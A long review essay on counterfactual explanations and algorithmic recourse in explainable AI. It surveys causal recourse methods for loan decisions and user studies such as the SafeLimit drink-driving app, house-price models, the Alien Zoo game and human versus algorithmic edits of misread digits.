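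Karimi and colleagues offer two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. The first assumes that the noise is added to each equation and follows a bell curve. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that averages over many curves that could fit the data, to estimate a range of possible results for the applicant. An action *A* qualifies only if

E[*h*] ≥ 0.5 + γ√Var[*h*],

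where *h* is now the model's score after the action and a score of 0.5 is enough for approval. The less certain the result, the further above 0.5 the expected score must be. A larger γ makes the advice safer but usually more demanding.

The second method estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant on the features that the action can't affect, and it makes no assumption about the form of the equations. Karimi and colleagues suggest the first method when the noise mostly reflects stable facts about the applicant, and the second when it also includes circumstances that might change before the next application.

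They tested both methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including income, savings and education. They had written the true equations relating these features, so they could check whether each piece of advice would work. When the bank used logistic regression, advice based on fitted straight-line equations worked for only 19% of applicants. The Gaussian-process method worked for 100% and the averaging method for 94%. Compared with the straight-line advice, the Gaussian-process method required changes about 17% larger, and the averaging method about 54% larger.

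The 19% is the most extreme result in the experiment and is not typical. The same straight-line equations gave advice that worked for 80% of applicants when the bank used a neural network and for 94% when it used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Still, advice that asks for the smallest change only just brings the applicant up to the threshold, so even a small error in the equations can make it fail.

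Both methods also need a correct diagram of which features affect which, and they assume that no hidden factor affects several features at once. This assumption is doubtful for real borrowers, because a supportive family, for example, could affect education, income and savings. Even so, Chou and colleagues knew of no other algorithm in their survey that tried to use a structural causal model with probabilities.

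Wachter and colleagues had avoided causal models, partly because accurate ones are difficult to build. They also pointed out that people can use counterfactual explanations to find errors in their data, and for this purpose it is reasonable to treat features as independent. If a clerk types a salary of $57,000 instead of $75,000, correcting the mistake doesn't change the applicant's savings. Minimal edits therefore seem better suited to contesting a decision, and causal recourse to planning how to qualify for a loan.

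### What a flipped decision leaves out

A tester can check the fidelity of a minimal edit by entering the altered data and seeing whether the decision flips, but good causal advice can fail this check. If the tester enters a salary of $85,000 and leaves savings at $25,000, the score is 210,000 and the software still refuses the loan. The advice to earn $85,000 is right for the applicant only because their savings will rise too. Unless the bank explains the part that savings play, the applicant might overestimate how much weight the software gives to salary, so the better advice could leave people with a less accurate idea of how the software works.

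A minimal edit that flips the decision can also mislead people. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) argues that counterfactual explanations can give a distorted account of a decision by selecting some reasons over others and by treating related features, such as weight and body mass index, as independent. An applicant who learns that savings of $30,000 would have been enough might reasonably but wrongly conclude that salary had nothing to do with the refusal.

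Flipping the decision does not make the applicant more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) calls a changed prediction "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement", and argues that recourse should achieve both. An applicant who borrows $5,000 from a friend and puts it in a savings account the day before applying would achieve acceptance, but would have another debt to repay.

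Advice of this sort may not work for long. A bank that sees such applicants default will probably retrain its model, and the new model may give savings less weight. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) makes this point and proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. This seems like the right goal, but achieving it requires knowing what causes people to repay loans.

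### Testing the advice on people

In their 2021 survey *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues in Dublin wrote that claims for counterfactual explanations rest on the assumption that people understand them, and that nobody had yet sufficiently proved this. When an explanation is meant to help people get a different decision, a good test would also measure whether they can use the advice.

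Lara Kirfel and Alice Liefgreen, in a 2021 workshop paper cited by Delaney and colleagues, report that actionability affects how people perceive counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 people to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan, and gave them either no explanation, an explanation of which features were relevant, or an actionable explanation. They emphasise that the effects may depend on which features an explanation focuses on. Both studies concern people's perceptions and reactions, but a person who likes a piece of advice may still fail to get the loan.

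Upadhyay and colleagues measured success directly in three experiments published in 2025. They describe their work as the first user study of whether counterfactuals are the best type of explanation for recourse. Participants played a college career counsellor whose students had been turned down for internships. Each student had a résumé showing zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a letter from the hiring manager explaining the rejection. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star to a skill. The goal was for the student to reapply successfully as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay their rent. Participants earned a small bonus for each success, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner.

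In the first experiment, the letter contained either a counterfactual explanation or "reason codes". The counterfactual showed one improved résumé that the company would have accepted. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, but not how many stars the student needed. Lenders already use lists like this to explain credit scores.

The timetable stood for circumstances an algorithm doesn't know about, such as childcare that prevents someone from working more hours. With half of the timetables, students could complete the courses in the counterfactual in two semesters. With the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different set would have got the student accepted after two.

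The researchers analysed the results of 100 participants, each of whom saw both types of explanation:

| Result | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, when the timetable suited the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, when it did not | 2.90 | 2.47 |

Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to produce more successful applications, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. When the timetable didn't suit the counterfactual, participants who saw it chose much slower plans. Most followed its recommendations closely and missed the faster route. More of the participants who saw reason codes took time into account and replaced a course in the most important skill with one that was available sooner.

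The counterfactuals in this experiment had perfect fidelity, since each one would have changed the decision. They gave participants one reliable route to being accepted but little help in finding a faster one, which required judging which other résumés the company would accept. A ranking of skills seems to have helped more with this. The task therefore partly tests understanding too, though less directly than forward simulation.

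The experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in real life, because the researchers designed the timetables to create them. The participants also advised imaginary students about a simple model with four features. People planning their own finances might think harder about alternatives or have fewer of them.

The other two experiments tested possible improvements on reason codes. Adding bars to show exactly how important each skill was did not significantly improve results. Showing two counterfactuals instead of one led to more successful applications than reason codes did, but participants still chose slower plans when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend that researchers who continue to work on counterfactuals offer people more than one.

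Another option is to adapt the advice to each person's constraints. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) examines this for causal recourse and finds that the resulting recommendations differ between groups in how much effort they require and how plausible they are.

In Upadhyay and colleagues' first experiment, 74% of participants preferred the counterfactual explanation. Many said it was more specific and made choosing courses easier. Reason codes were less popular in all three experiments, even though participants who used them did as well or better on at least some measures. If the researchers had asked only about preferences, they would have concluded that counterfactuals were better and missed the extra semester that many of the students had to wait.

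## What people learn from the explanations of a drink-driving app

The counsellors in that experiment had to reverse one decision at a time. Learning from explanations to predict software's decisions about other people is harder. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested whether people could do this with SafeLimit, a simulated app that classifies people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving.

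The app's output depends on five features: units of alcohol, body weight, minutes spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty. The researchers calculated it with the Widmark equation, a common way of estimating blood alcohol, so they knew exactly what determined each decision. To write a counterfactual explanation, they changed one feature in steps until the decision flipped. The explanations therefore matched how the app worked, and any failure to learn from them can't be blamed on errors in the explanations.

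### Learning to predict the app

The researchers recruited 127 people online and divided them into three groups. In the training phase, participants saw the details of 40 drinkers, one at a time, and guessed whether each was over the limit. They then saw the app's answer and a sentence about it. The counterfactual group read sentences such as "If John had drunk 3 units instead of 4 units ..." The causal group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and the control group read only "John is over the limit".

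In the test phase, all participants judged 40 new drinkers without seeing any answers or explanations, so this phase tested forward simulation. They then rated eight statements about their satisfaction with the explanations, such as "From the explanation, I understand how the app works", and eight about their trust in the app.

| Result | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
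| Participants | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's answers significantly better than the control group, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. The counterfactual group's advantage over the control group was small, at 4.6 percentage points, or about two more correct answers in every 40. Someone who guessed "over" every time would have got half of them right. The control group also saw the app's answers during training, so its 59% accuracy includes whatever people learned from examples alone.

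The ratings followed a different order. Participants were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more when it gave counterfactual explanations. The control group's ratings fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The control explanation, "John is over the limit", is close to a placebo, yet people rated it at least as highly as one that named a real cause.

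Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal sentences disappointed people because they contained nothing new. Participants could already see in the table that John had drunk 4 units. The counterfactual sentence added the fact that 3 units would have been all right. The experiment therefore compared explanations that differed in information as well as wording.

Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds two experiments with 136 and 211 people. Warren concludes that counterfactual explanations improve understanding, that people prefer them, and that they are slightly better than causal ones. The last conclusion needs some caution, because the difference between the two in the first experiment could easily have been due to chance.

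### Why gender was easier than weight

Participants got better between the two phases at cases where the deciding feature was gender or stomach fullness, but not at cases where it was units of alcohol, weight or duration. Gender and stomach fullness are categorical features, with two possible values each, while the other three are continuous. The improvement didn't depend on which explanation people had received, so it seems to have come from practice.

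Warren and colleagues think people struggle to keep track of many values. In the experiment, weight took 36 values and duration took 60. They recommend that algorithms choose a categorical feature when it would explain a decision as well as a continuous one. An applicant might find advice to move a credit score "from bad to good" easier to follow than advice to move it from 3.4 to 4.6. None of the 100 or more counterfactual methods they knew of gave categorical features priority. A second paper by the team, *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023), is about the distinction between the two kinds of feature, and Warren's thesis proposes an algorithm that always produces categorical explanations.

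However, the researchers' choice of cases may also have produced this result. They used a case for gender only if switching the person's gender changed the decision. Women generally reach a higher blood alcohol level than men of the same weight who drink the same amount, so in these cases the women should all have been over the limit and the men all under it. Someone who learned only that rule would have got every gender case right. A similar rule, that people with an empty stomach are over the limit and people with a full one are under it, would have worked equally well for the stomach cases. There was no such shortcut for weight, because a person of 75 kg can be on either side of the limit depending on what they drank.

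People may therefore have done better on categorical features because the value revealed the answer, not because two values are easier to think about than 36. A bank's categories would seldom reveal the answer in this way.

### "Because" and "if only"

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) describes psychological research on why causal and counterfactual explanations might affect people differently. When people explain a car crash with "because", they tend to name a strong cause that usually goes with such outcomes, such as a drunk driver. When they think "if only", they tend to pick a background condition that could have prevented the crash, such as the route the victim took home. A listener might reasonably take a "because" explanation as a claim about what was to blame and an "if only" explanation as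 a hint about what to do next time.

People also seem to picture more when they hear a counterfactual than when they hear a causal statement. In eye-tracking experiments, they looked at images of both the facts and the imagined alternative when they heard a counterfactual, but only at images of the facts when they heard a causal statement. Keeping two possibilities in mind gives people more to reason with but takes more effort. That effort may be why people reflecting on a bad event spontaneously produce about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones.

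In the drink-driving experiments, the researchers chose one feature and named it in both the "because" and the "if only" sentences, so participants never saw the different causes that people naturally pick for each. The experiments can show whether the form of an explanation matters, but not whether an algorithm has picked the cause that a person would.

### The same app with unfamiliar features

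Celar and Byrne ran four experiments with a shorter version of the task. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were for 16 cases, then judged 16 new cases without explanations. Every group saw explanations for the first 16 cases, so the results show which kind helped more but not how much either kind helped.

Half of the participants used SafeLimit. The other half used ChemSafe, an invented app that classifies chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with the features renamed, so units of alcohol became pH, for example, and stomach fullness became a "PNEC rating". Any difference in results between the apps therefore came from what people already knew or believed about the subject.

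In the first and third experiments, participants predicted the app's decision. In the second and fourth, they imagined the details were their own and decided whether to drive or to handle the chemical. The percentages show how often their answers matched the app's.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | App's decisions | SafeLimit | ChemSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Predict the app | Correct | 66% | 56% |
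| 2 | 173 | Decide for oneself | Correct | 63% | 57% |
| 3a | 184 | Predict the app | Reversed | 42% | 52% |
| 3b | 186 | Decide for oneself | Reversed | 43% | 53% |

In the first experiment, people found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. Familiarity with the app's rule affected their accuracy more. With ChemSafe, people got 56% of predictions right, or about 9 out of 16, when guessing would give 8. Sixteen examples with accurate explanations had taught them almost nothing about a rule they didn't already partly know.

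The second experiment is the best evidence for counterfactuals, because the group that received them made significantly more accurate decisions overall. But that group did better only for good outcomes (drinkers under the limit or safe chemicals), where it was right about 15 percentage points more often. For bad outcomes, the causal group was right about 8 points more often.

Celar and Byrne suggest that people pay most attention to an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. Counterfactual explanations of good outcomes do this ("he would have been over the limit if..."), as do causal explanations of bad outcomes. But some of the counterfactual group's advantage may reflect greater boldness, which is not clearly desirable in users of a drink-driving app, rather than greater knowledge. The group was right more often about good outcomes and less often about bad ones. Since participants had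 only two options, this means the group chose to drive, or to handle the chemical, more often in both kinds of case.

The result is also awkward for the refused loan applicant. A refusal is a bad outcome, and for bad outcomes "because" worked better.

### An accurate explanation of an absurd app

In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and every explanation. For example, SafeLimit might classify a sober-looking drinker as over the limit and explain that drinking more would have put them under it. SafeLimit users found these explanations much less helpful than ChemSafe users did, and their answers matched the app's less often than guesses would have. They were still more confident than the ChemSafe users.

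Celar and Byrne call the reversed explanations incorrect, which they are as claims about alcohol. But they were accurate about the app, because an app that always gives the opposite of the Widmark answer would classify someone as under the limit because they drank more. The explanations had fidelity without plausibility, and people who knew something about drinking didn't use them to predict what the app would do next.

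When SafeLimit was correct, people's predictions agreed with the Widmark equation 66% of the time. When it was reversed, 42% of predictions matched the app, so 58% agreed with the equation. Replacing all 16 decisions and explanations with their opposites therefore moved people's answers by only about 8 percentage points, which is a rough measure of how much they learned. Otherwise, their answers seem to reflect what they believed about alcohol before they started.

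This is a problem for forward simulation as a test of understanding. People can score well on a familiar subject because what they already know overlaps with the software's rules, even if the explanations taught them nothing. A control group without explanations, like the one Warren and colleagues used, partly solves this, but an unfamiliar or reversed rule is a stricter test.

Participants perhaps had good reason to ignore the evidence. They had heard that the app was designed to predict whether people were over the limit, and Celar and Byrne suspect they assumed it was meant to give correct answers. A real app that was wrong every time would not reach the market. A more realistic version would be wrong about only one kind of drinker, and the experiments don't show whether an explanation would help people notice those errors.

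### Insulin doses and house prices

Other experiments have found even less benefit. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. Participants saw rules that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative, contrasting examples, or no explanation. According to Warren and colleagues, neither kind of explanation helped people predict the app's advice or the correct dose. But people who saw the rules were better at identifying which feature had determined the advice in a given case, and felt that they understood the app better. Participants also tended to follow the app's advice when it was wrong.

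Users of the reversed SafeLimit trusted their own judgement instead. Most people know more about drinking than about insulin, so this difference fits Celar and Byrne's results on familiarity. Explanations may offer the least protection to people who know little about a subject and so most need the app's help.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked whether the problem was giving people a single counterfactual. A point explanation might say that a model would have valued a house at €50,000 less if its living area had been 95 square metres. An interval explanation would give a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive point explanations, interval explanations, SHAP feature scores or no explanation. The model was a random forest with ten features, so unlike SafeLimit it had no simple formula for people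 to learn.

Each participant completed three tasks:

1. For 20 houses, they saw the model's valuation and the explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the control group.
2. For 20 more houses, they saw neither before they estimated both the true price and the model's valuation. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

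On a standardised scale, intervals reduced errors in the first task by 0.16, points by 0.12 and feature scores by 0.10. Only the reduction for intervals was statistically significant, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. These results support a weaker claim than Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior.

Participants could also do the first task without understanding the model. They could see its valuation, and people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model. An explanation that persuaded someone to stay closer to the valuation would have improved their answers without teaching them how the model works. The second task is the one that tests forward simulation, and intervals did not help participants with it.

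### A preference that depends on the situation

People do not always like counterfactuals either. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) built software that generates counterfactual explanations for smart homes and offices, where devices follow rules such as "if the sun has set, turn on the lamp". They showed 17 people they knew six scenes in which a device did something puzzling. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

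Participants ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also ranked them last more often. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing and the explanation told them how. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of causal explanations at 4.24 and that of counterfactuals at 2.94. They rated the content at 3.53 and 3.65, a difference too small to be meaningful with 17 people.

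Unlike the SafeLimit sentences, these pairs sometimes named different causes. In one scene, the lights were at 70% "because there is only a single person in the room", but would have been at 100% "if a device was connected to the beamer". This is close to the natural difference between "because" and "if only", since the software prioritises changes the user can make. Some of the causal explanations were also weak alternatives. For example, "The speaker remains off because no rule was executed" would not satisfy many people. Trapp and colleagues did not test whether either kind of explanation helped participants predict what a device would do.

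### What the differences between tasks can explain

A counterfactual explanation gives people one point at which a decision changes. This should be most useful when the question has two possible answers and the new case is similar to the old one, as with SafeLimit. It should be less useful for estimating a house price from ten features, where knowing how to lower one valuation by €50,000 does little to help people value the next house. This could explain why Warren and colleagues found a benefit from single counterfactuals and Röber and colleagues did not. But a benefit of two more correct answers out of 40 is easy to miss, so the two results may not conflict.

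Celar and Byrne come closest to isolating the effect of the task. Their first two experiments differed little except in whether participants predicted the app's decision or made their own, and counterfactuals led to better answers only in the second experiment. They think people reason more carefully with counterfactuals about their own choices. This is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign people from the same pool to the two tasks, and the participants differed. Their average age was 25 in the first experiment and 36 in the second, and the second left out people with strong views against drink-driving or handling unsafe chemicals.

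Differences between tasks explain less about the ratings. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the explanations people liked best went with the best predictions, but people were least satisfied with the causal sentences, even though the group that received them predicted at least as well as the group with no explanation. In Celar and Byrne's first experiment, people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations, although the counterfactuals helped them no more. In the insulin study, people felt that they understood the app better but were no better at predicting what it would do.

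So satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, even though it doesn't fall as accuracy rises. The larger worry is that a satisfying explanation may lead people to trust software they still can't predict. In the house-price experiment, something similar showed up in what people did rather than what they said. Those who received intervals let the model make more decisions, although they predicted its valuations no better than anyone else.

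## How people and algorithms correct a misread digit

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own explanations, whereas the experiments on SafeLimit, insulin and house prices gave people explanations that somebody else had chosen. They showed students handwritten digits that a neural network had misread and had them edit each image so that the network would read it correctly. Four algorithms then edited the same images. The students made much larger changes than three of the algorithms did, and their digits were more typical examples of the correct number. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people don't explain by making minimal edits, although most counterfactual algorithms are designed to find them.

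The network learned to read digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. It misread 107 of the test images, an accuracy of 98.93%, and the researchers picked 50 of those errors at random. They trained a second network of the same design on doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas, and picked 30 of its 447 errors.

### Three additions to the minimal edit

The algorithm that Delaney and colleagues call Min-Edit is the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed for loans, except that it changes the brightness of pixels instead of salary and savings. Its changes to images are often nearly invisible. CEM-PN, VLK and Revise are each designed to produce more realistic changes.

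CEM-PN comes from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The "PN" stands for pertinent negatives, which are features whose absence matters to a classification. A doctor who sees a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, will probably diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. The sputum and chills are pertinent negatives. In one of the paper's digit examples, a 3 lacks a short horizontal line at the top that would have made the network read it as a 5.

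To find such a line, the algorithm looks for a change δ to the pixels of the image *x* that solves

min<sub>δ</sub> *c* · *f*(*x* + δ) + β Σ<sub>k</sub> |δ<sub>k</sub>| + Σ<sub>k</sub> δ<sub>k</sub>² + γ ‖*x* + δ − AE(*x* + δ)‖².

The term *f* is the old label's remaining lead over its closest rival, so reducing it pushes the network towards another label. The β term penalises every change, which leaves most pixels as they were, and the squared term discourages a large change to any one pixel. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds digits well and other patterns badly, so if it rebuilds the edited image badly, that image probably no longer looks like a digit.

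CEM-PN can add to an image but can't erase anything. If a stray stroke closes the bottom of a 5 and the network classifies the digit as a 6, CEM-PN can't make the obvious correction, which is to remove the stroke.

VLK takes its name from its inventors, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), who described it in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*. They point out that an edited example can resemble the data in general without resembling the class it is supposed to join. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone would raise the valuation above that. The altered house would have the bedrooms of an expensive house and the floor area of a cheap one. To avoid such results, VLK adds another term to the sum:

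θ ‖ENC(*x* + δ) − proto‖²

ENC is the half of the autoencoder that turns an image into a code, and "proto" is a prototype, a typical example of the new class. To make a prototype of a 5, the algorithm takes the five images labelled 5 whose codes are closest to the original image's and averages those codes. The extra term pulls the edited image towards the prototype.

In Van Looveren and Klaise's test on digits, adding the prototype term cut the average search from 13 seconds to 3 and improved both of their interpretability scores. But they defined an interpretable counterfactual as one close to the training data, and computed both scores without asking anyone whether the images made sense.

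Revise comes from *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019), which was mainly about credit decisions. It uses a generative model, a network that can turn any code into a complete image, and searches among the codes instead of the pixels:

1. Convert the original image into a code.
2. Change the code slightly, in the direction that brings the network closer to the desired label without taking the image too far from the original.
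3. Turn the new code back into an image and check the label. If it hasn't changed, repeat step 2.

Because the generative model redraws the whole image, any part of it can change. According to *Clarity* (2022), Revise's images are generally better and less noisy than those from searches over pixels, but some are still unrealistic. In the credit data, Revise also recommended an unrealistic record for one client, in which the most recent bill was 2,060 but the largest bill of the past six months was only 1,549.

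### What the students drew

The 42 students who edited digits were studying computer science at University College Dublin. They worked on one image at a time with an on-screen pen and eraser. For each image, they read the correct digit and the one the program had mistaken it for. Half were told to make changes "to help the program correctly label the image", and the other half to make "the smallest possible changes needed" to do so. Five more students edited the doodles, without being told to keep their changes small.

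Each algorithm produced one edit per image, so the researchers averaged the students' edits of each image, pixel by pixel, to get a single human edit. These averages were significantly further from the original digits than the edits by Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK. Students who tried to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than those three algorithms. Revise, by contrast, made a larger total change to the pixels than the students did, though there was no reliable difference in straight-line distance.

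Delaney and colleagues measured the network's confidence in an edited image by running the network many times with different neurons switched off at random and averaging the results. They also used the edited images as training data for a simple classifier, which labels a new image by finding the most similar images it already has. The training score in the table is this classifier's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on carefully chosen prototypes.

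| Edits by | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles | Training score, digits | Training score, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1 | 56.0 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3 | 45.9 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8 | 49.4 |

The difference in confidence is large, but the training scores for digits are much closer. The simple classifier reaches an accuracy of about 76% with fifty prototypes, which implies about 38% with the students' digits and about 37% with VLK's. On another measure, of whether an image has close neighbours in the data, Revise and VLK scored slightly or clearly better than the students.

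The researchers also compared the edits directly with prototypes of the correct label. They counted two images as similar if training on either would change the network's weights in a similar way. By this measure, the students' edits were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's, for both digits and doodles.

The network misclassified a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, and the students added rotor blades. Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK changed a few pixels so slightly that the doodle looks the same, and Revise failed to produce anything, as it did for many of the doodles. The network also misclassified an unfinished pizza as a mushroom, and the students filled in the missing parts. They could erase as well as draw, but they drew more often. This fits psychologist Ruth Byrne's observation that people's counterfactuals tend to add something to a situation rather than remove something.

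The results for Revise suggest that the students' edits differed from the algorithms' in content as well as size. Revise changed the digits about as much as the students did, yet the network classified its images with the least confidence. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people do look for small differences, but measure them in meaningful parts, such as a rotor blade, rather than in pixels. This is plausible for the helicopter, where the students added one part and changed nothing else, but the evidence comes from drawings by five people.

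### Helping the program or explaining its error

The main difficulty with the study is that the students were trying to help a program label an image rather than explain why it had failed. If a clerk can't read a handwritten 5, people help by writing a clearer 5, not by looking for the faintest mark that could change the clerk's mind. According to its abstract, a later version of the paper by Delaney and colleagues proposes an analysis based on "explanation goals" to account for the difference between people and algorithms, which is probably the right approach.

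The students also had less information than the algorithms. An algorithm can run the network after every step and stop as soon as the label changes. The students could draw, erase and reset, but apparently could not check the network's new label. Someone who doesn't know where the decision boundary is may make a large edit to be safe, even when told to keep it small. The students' large edits are therefore weak evidence that they considered large edits better explanations.

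Language models have a similar difficulty with their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million, and then say how the input would have had to differ for the prediction to change. The models' answers usually changed the prediction but went much further than necessary. When o3, an OpenAI model, had to turn a cheaper house into one above the threshold, it gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. In a task about income, the share of answers that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Much stronger models released since then may do better, but the experiment shows that the same model can make large or small edits depending on the instructions,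 without identifying where its prediction would change in either case.

The gap in confidence also comes partly from how the algorithms work, because a search that stops just past the boundary leaves the network unsure. CEM-PN and VLK both have a setting, κ, that rewards going further until the new label leads by a chosen margin. A fairer test would raise κ until the network was as confident in the algorithms' images as in the students', then check whether the algorithms had produced anything like a rotor blade. CEM-PN's published formula also accepts any new label, while the students knew the correct one.

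If one student adds a stroke on the left and another adds one on the right, averaging their edits produces an image with two strokes at half strength. The average image can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so the students' edits were, if anything, larger on average than the reported distances. Averaging also smooths out shaky lines and odd choices, so it may have made the human edits look more typical than most of the drawings were.

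The sample was also narrow. The participants were computer science students, who may know that networks learn from clear examples and may have drawn with that in mind. People without that knowledge might edit differently, as might people explaining the error to a friend. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with either group.

Even if people naturally explain by making large edits, these give less information about the network than small ones. If the refused loan applicant from earlier, who earned $75,000, were told that a salary of $300,000 would have been enough, that would be true, but the applicant would not learn that $100,000 would also have been enough. Similarly, the rotor blades show that the network can recognise a helicopter with blades, but not whether half a blade would have been enough. The algorithms' edits are closer to the boundary, so they give more information about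 where it is, but only to someone who can see the edits.

### Which counterfactuals people rate highly

Delaney and colleagues write that people "prefer" counterfactuals that resemble prototypes. Their experiment doesn't test this, because nobody chose between the students' edits and the algorithms'. They do cite studies by Maximilian Förster and colleagues, in which people rated how typical, realistic and suitable counterfactuals were. A method Förster's team designed scored better than a version of Wachter and colleagues' search.

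A newer study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such preferences depend on the subject matter. It used VLK to make 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers had 167 people rate the counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and detail, and compared the ratings with seven computed scores, including the number of features changed and the distance from the original.

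Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one score was significantly related to the overall rating, with a correlation of 0.31. It measures how much closer the altered case is to its new class than to any other class, which is similar to closeness to a prototype. The other six scores all had correlations below 0.1 in size. Within individual topics, some correlations were stronger but differed in direction. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. For heart disease, no score was significantly related to the ratings. Combinations of scores didn't reliably predict the ratings either.

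The direction of these preferences is uncertain because 1 meant "definitely yes" on the questionnaire and 4 meant "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before their analysis, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms and less comprehensive ones for obesity. Either way, preferences differed between topics, and neither small distance nor closeness to a class was a reliable substitute for asking people. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could easily have missed moderate relationships.

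### Which counterfactuals people learn from

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used a game called Alien Zoo to measure how much people learn from counterfactuals. Players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows or shrinks depending on its diet, but the players don't know which plants matter. Plants 1 and 3 have no effect. The pack's growth increases with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also includes one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5.

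Players chose a diet 12 times. After every two choices, they saw counterfactuals showing what would have worked better. One group received the closest counterfactuals, which changed the player's diet as little as possible. The other received "plausible" counterfactuals, which had to come from the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to teach people more.

The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed the results of 74, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. Contrary to the prediction, the group with the closest counterfactuals raised larger packs. The difference was statistically significant only in the last two rounds, partly because growth compounds. A pack of 10 that doubles every round reaches 160 after four rounds, so small differences in skill show up late.

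Players in both groups rated the explanations about equally helpful and usable. They also identified which plants mattered about equally well, getting roughly three answers out of five right, when guessing would give two and a half. The group shown the closest counterfactuals fed the aliens better but was no better at explaining how. Delaney and colleagues cite this experiment as finding no evidence that people could tell the two kinds of counterfactual apart. That fits the ratings but leaves out the difference in learning.

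Kuhl and colleagues offer several explanations. Players knew nothing about aliens, so a realistic diet can't have seemed more natural to them than any other. A small change may have been easier to take in, and feeling that they had narrowly missed a better result may have motivated players to improve.

A small change also makes it easier to see what matters. Suppose a player offers five leaves of plant 2 and nothing else. The closest counterfactual under the game's rule adds one leaf of plant 4, so the player can see which condition was missing. The nearest suitable diet in the training data might also add leaves of plants 1 and 3, and the player couldn't tell that these were irrelevant.

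However, the "plausible" diets were not plausible in the ordinary sense. The full data contained every possible diet equally often, and the researchers trained the model on a random sample so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A diet in the sample was therefore no more typical than one outside it. The experiment shows that people can learn more from closer counterfactuals than from distant ones, but not that closeness is better than realism when people know what is realistic.

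It also doesn't test anything like the students' drawings. Röber and colleagues take those drawings as a hint that people may benefit from explanations more general than a single altered case, and they see their own results with ranges of house features as support. But the ranges didn't help people predict the model's valuations.

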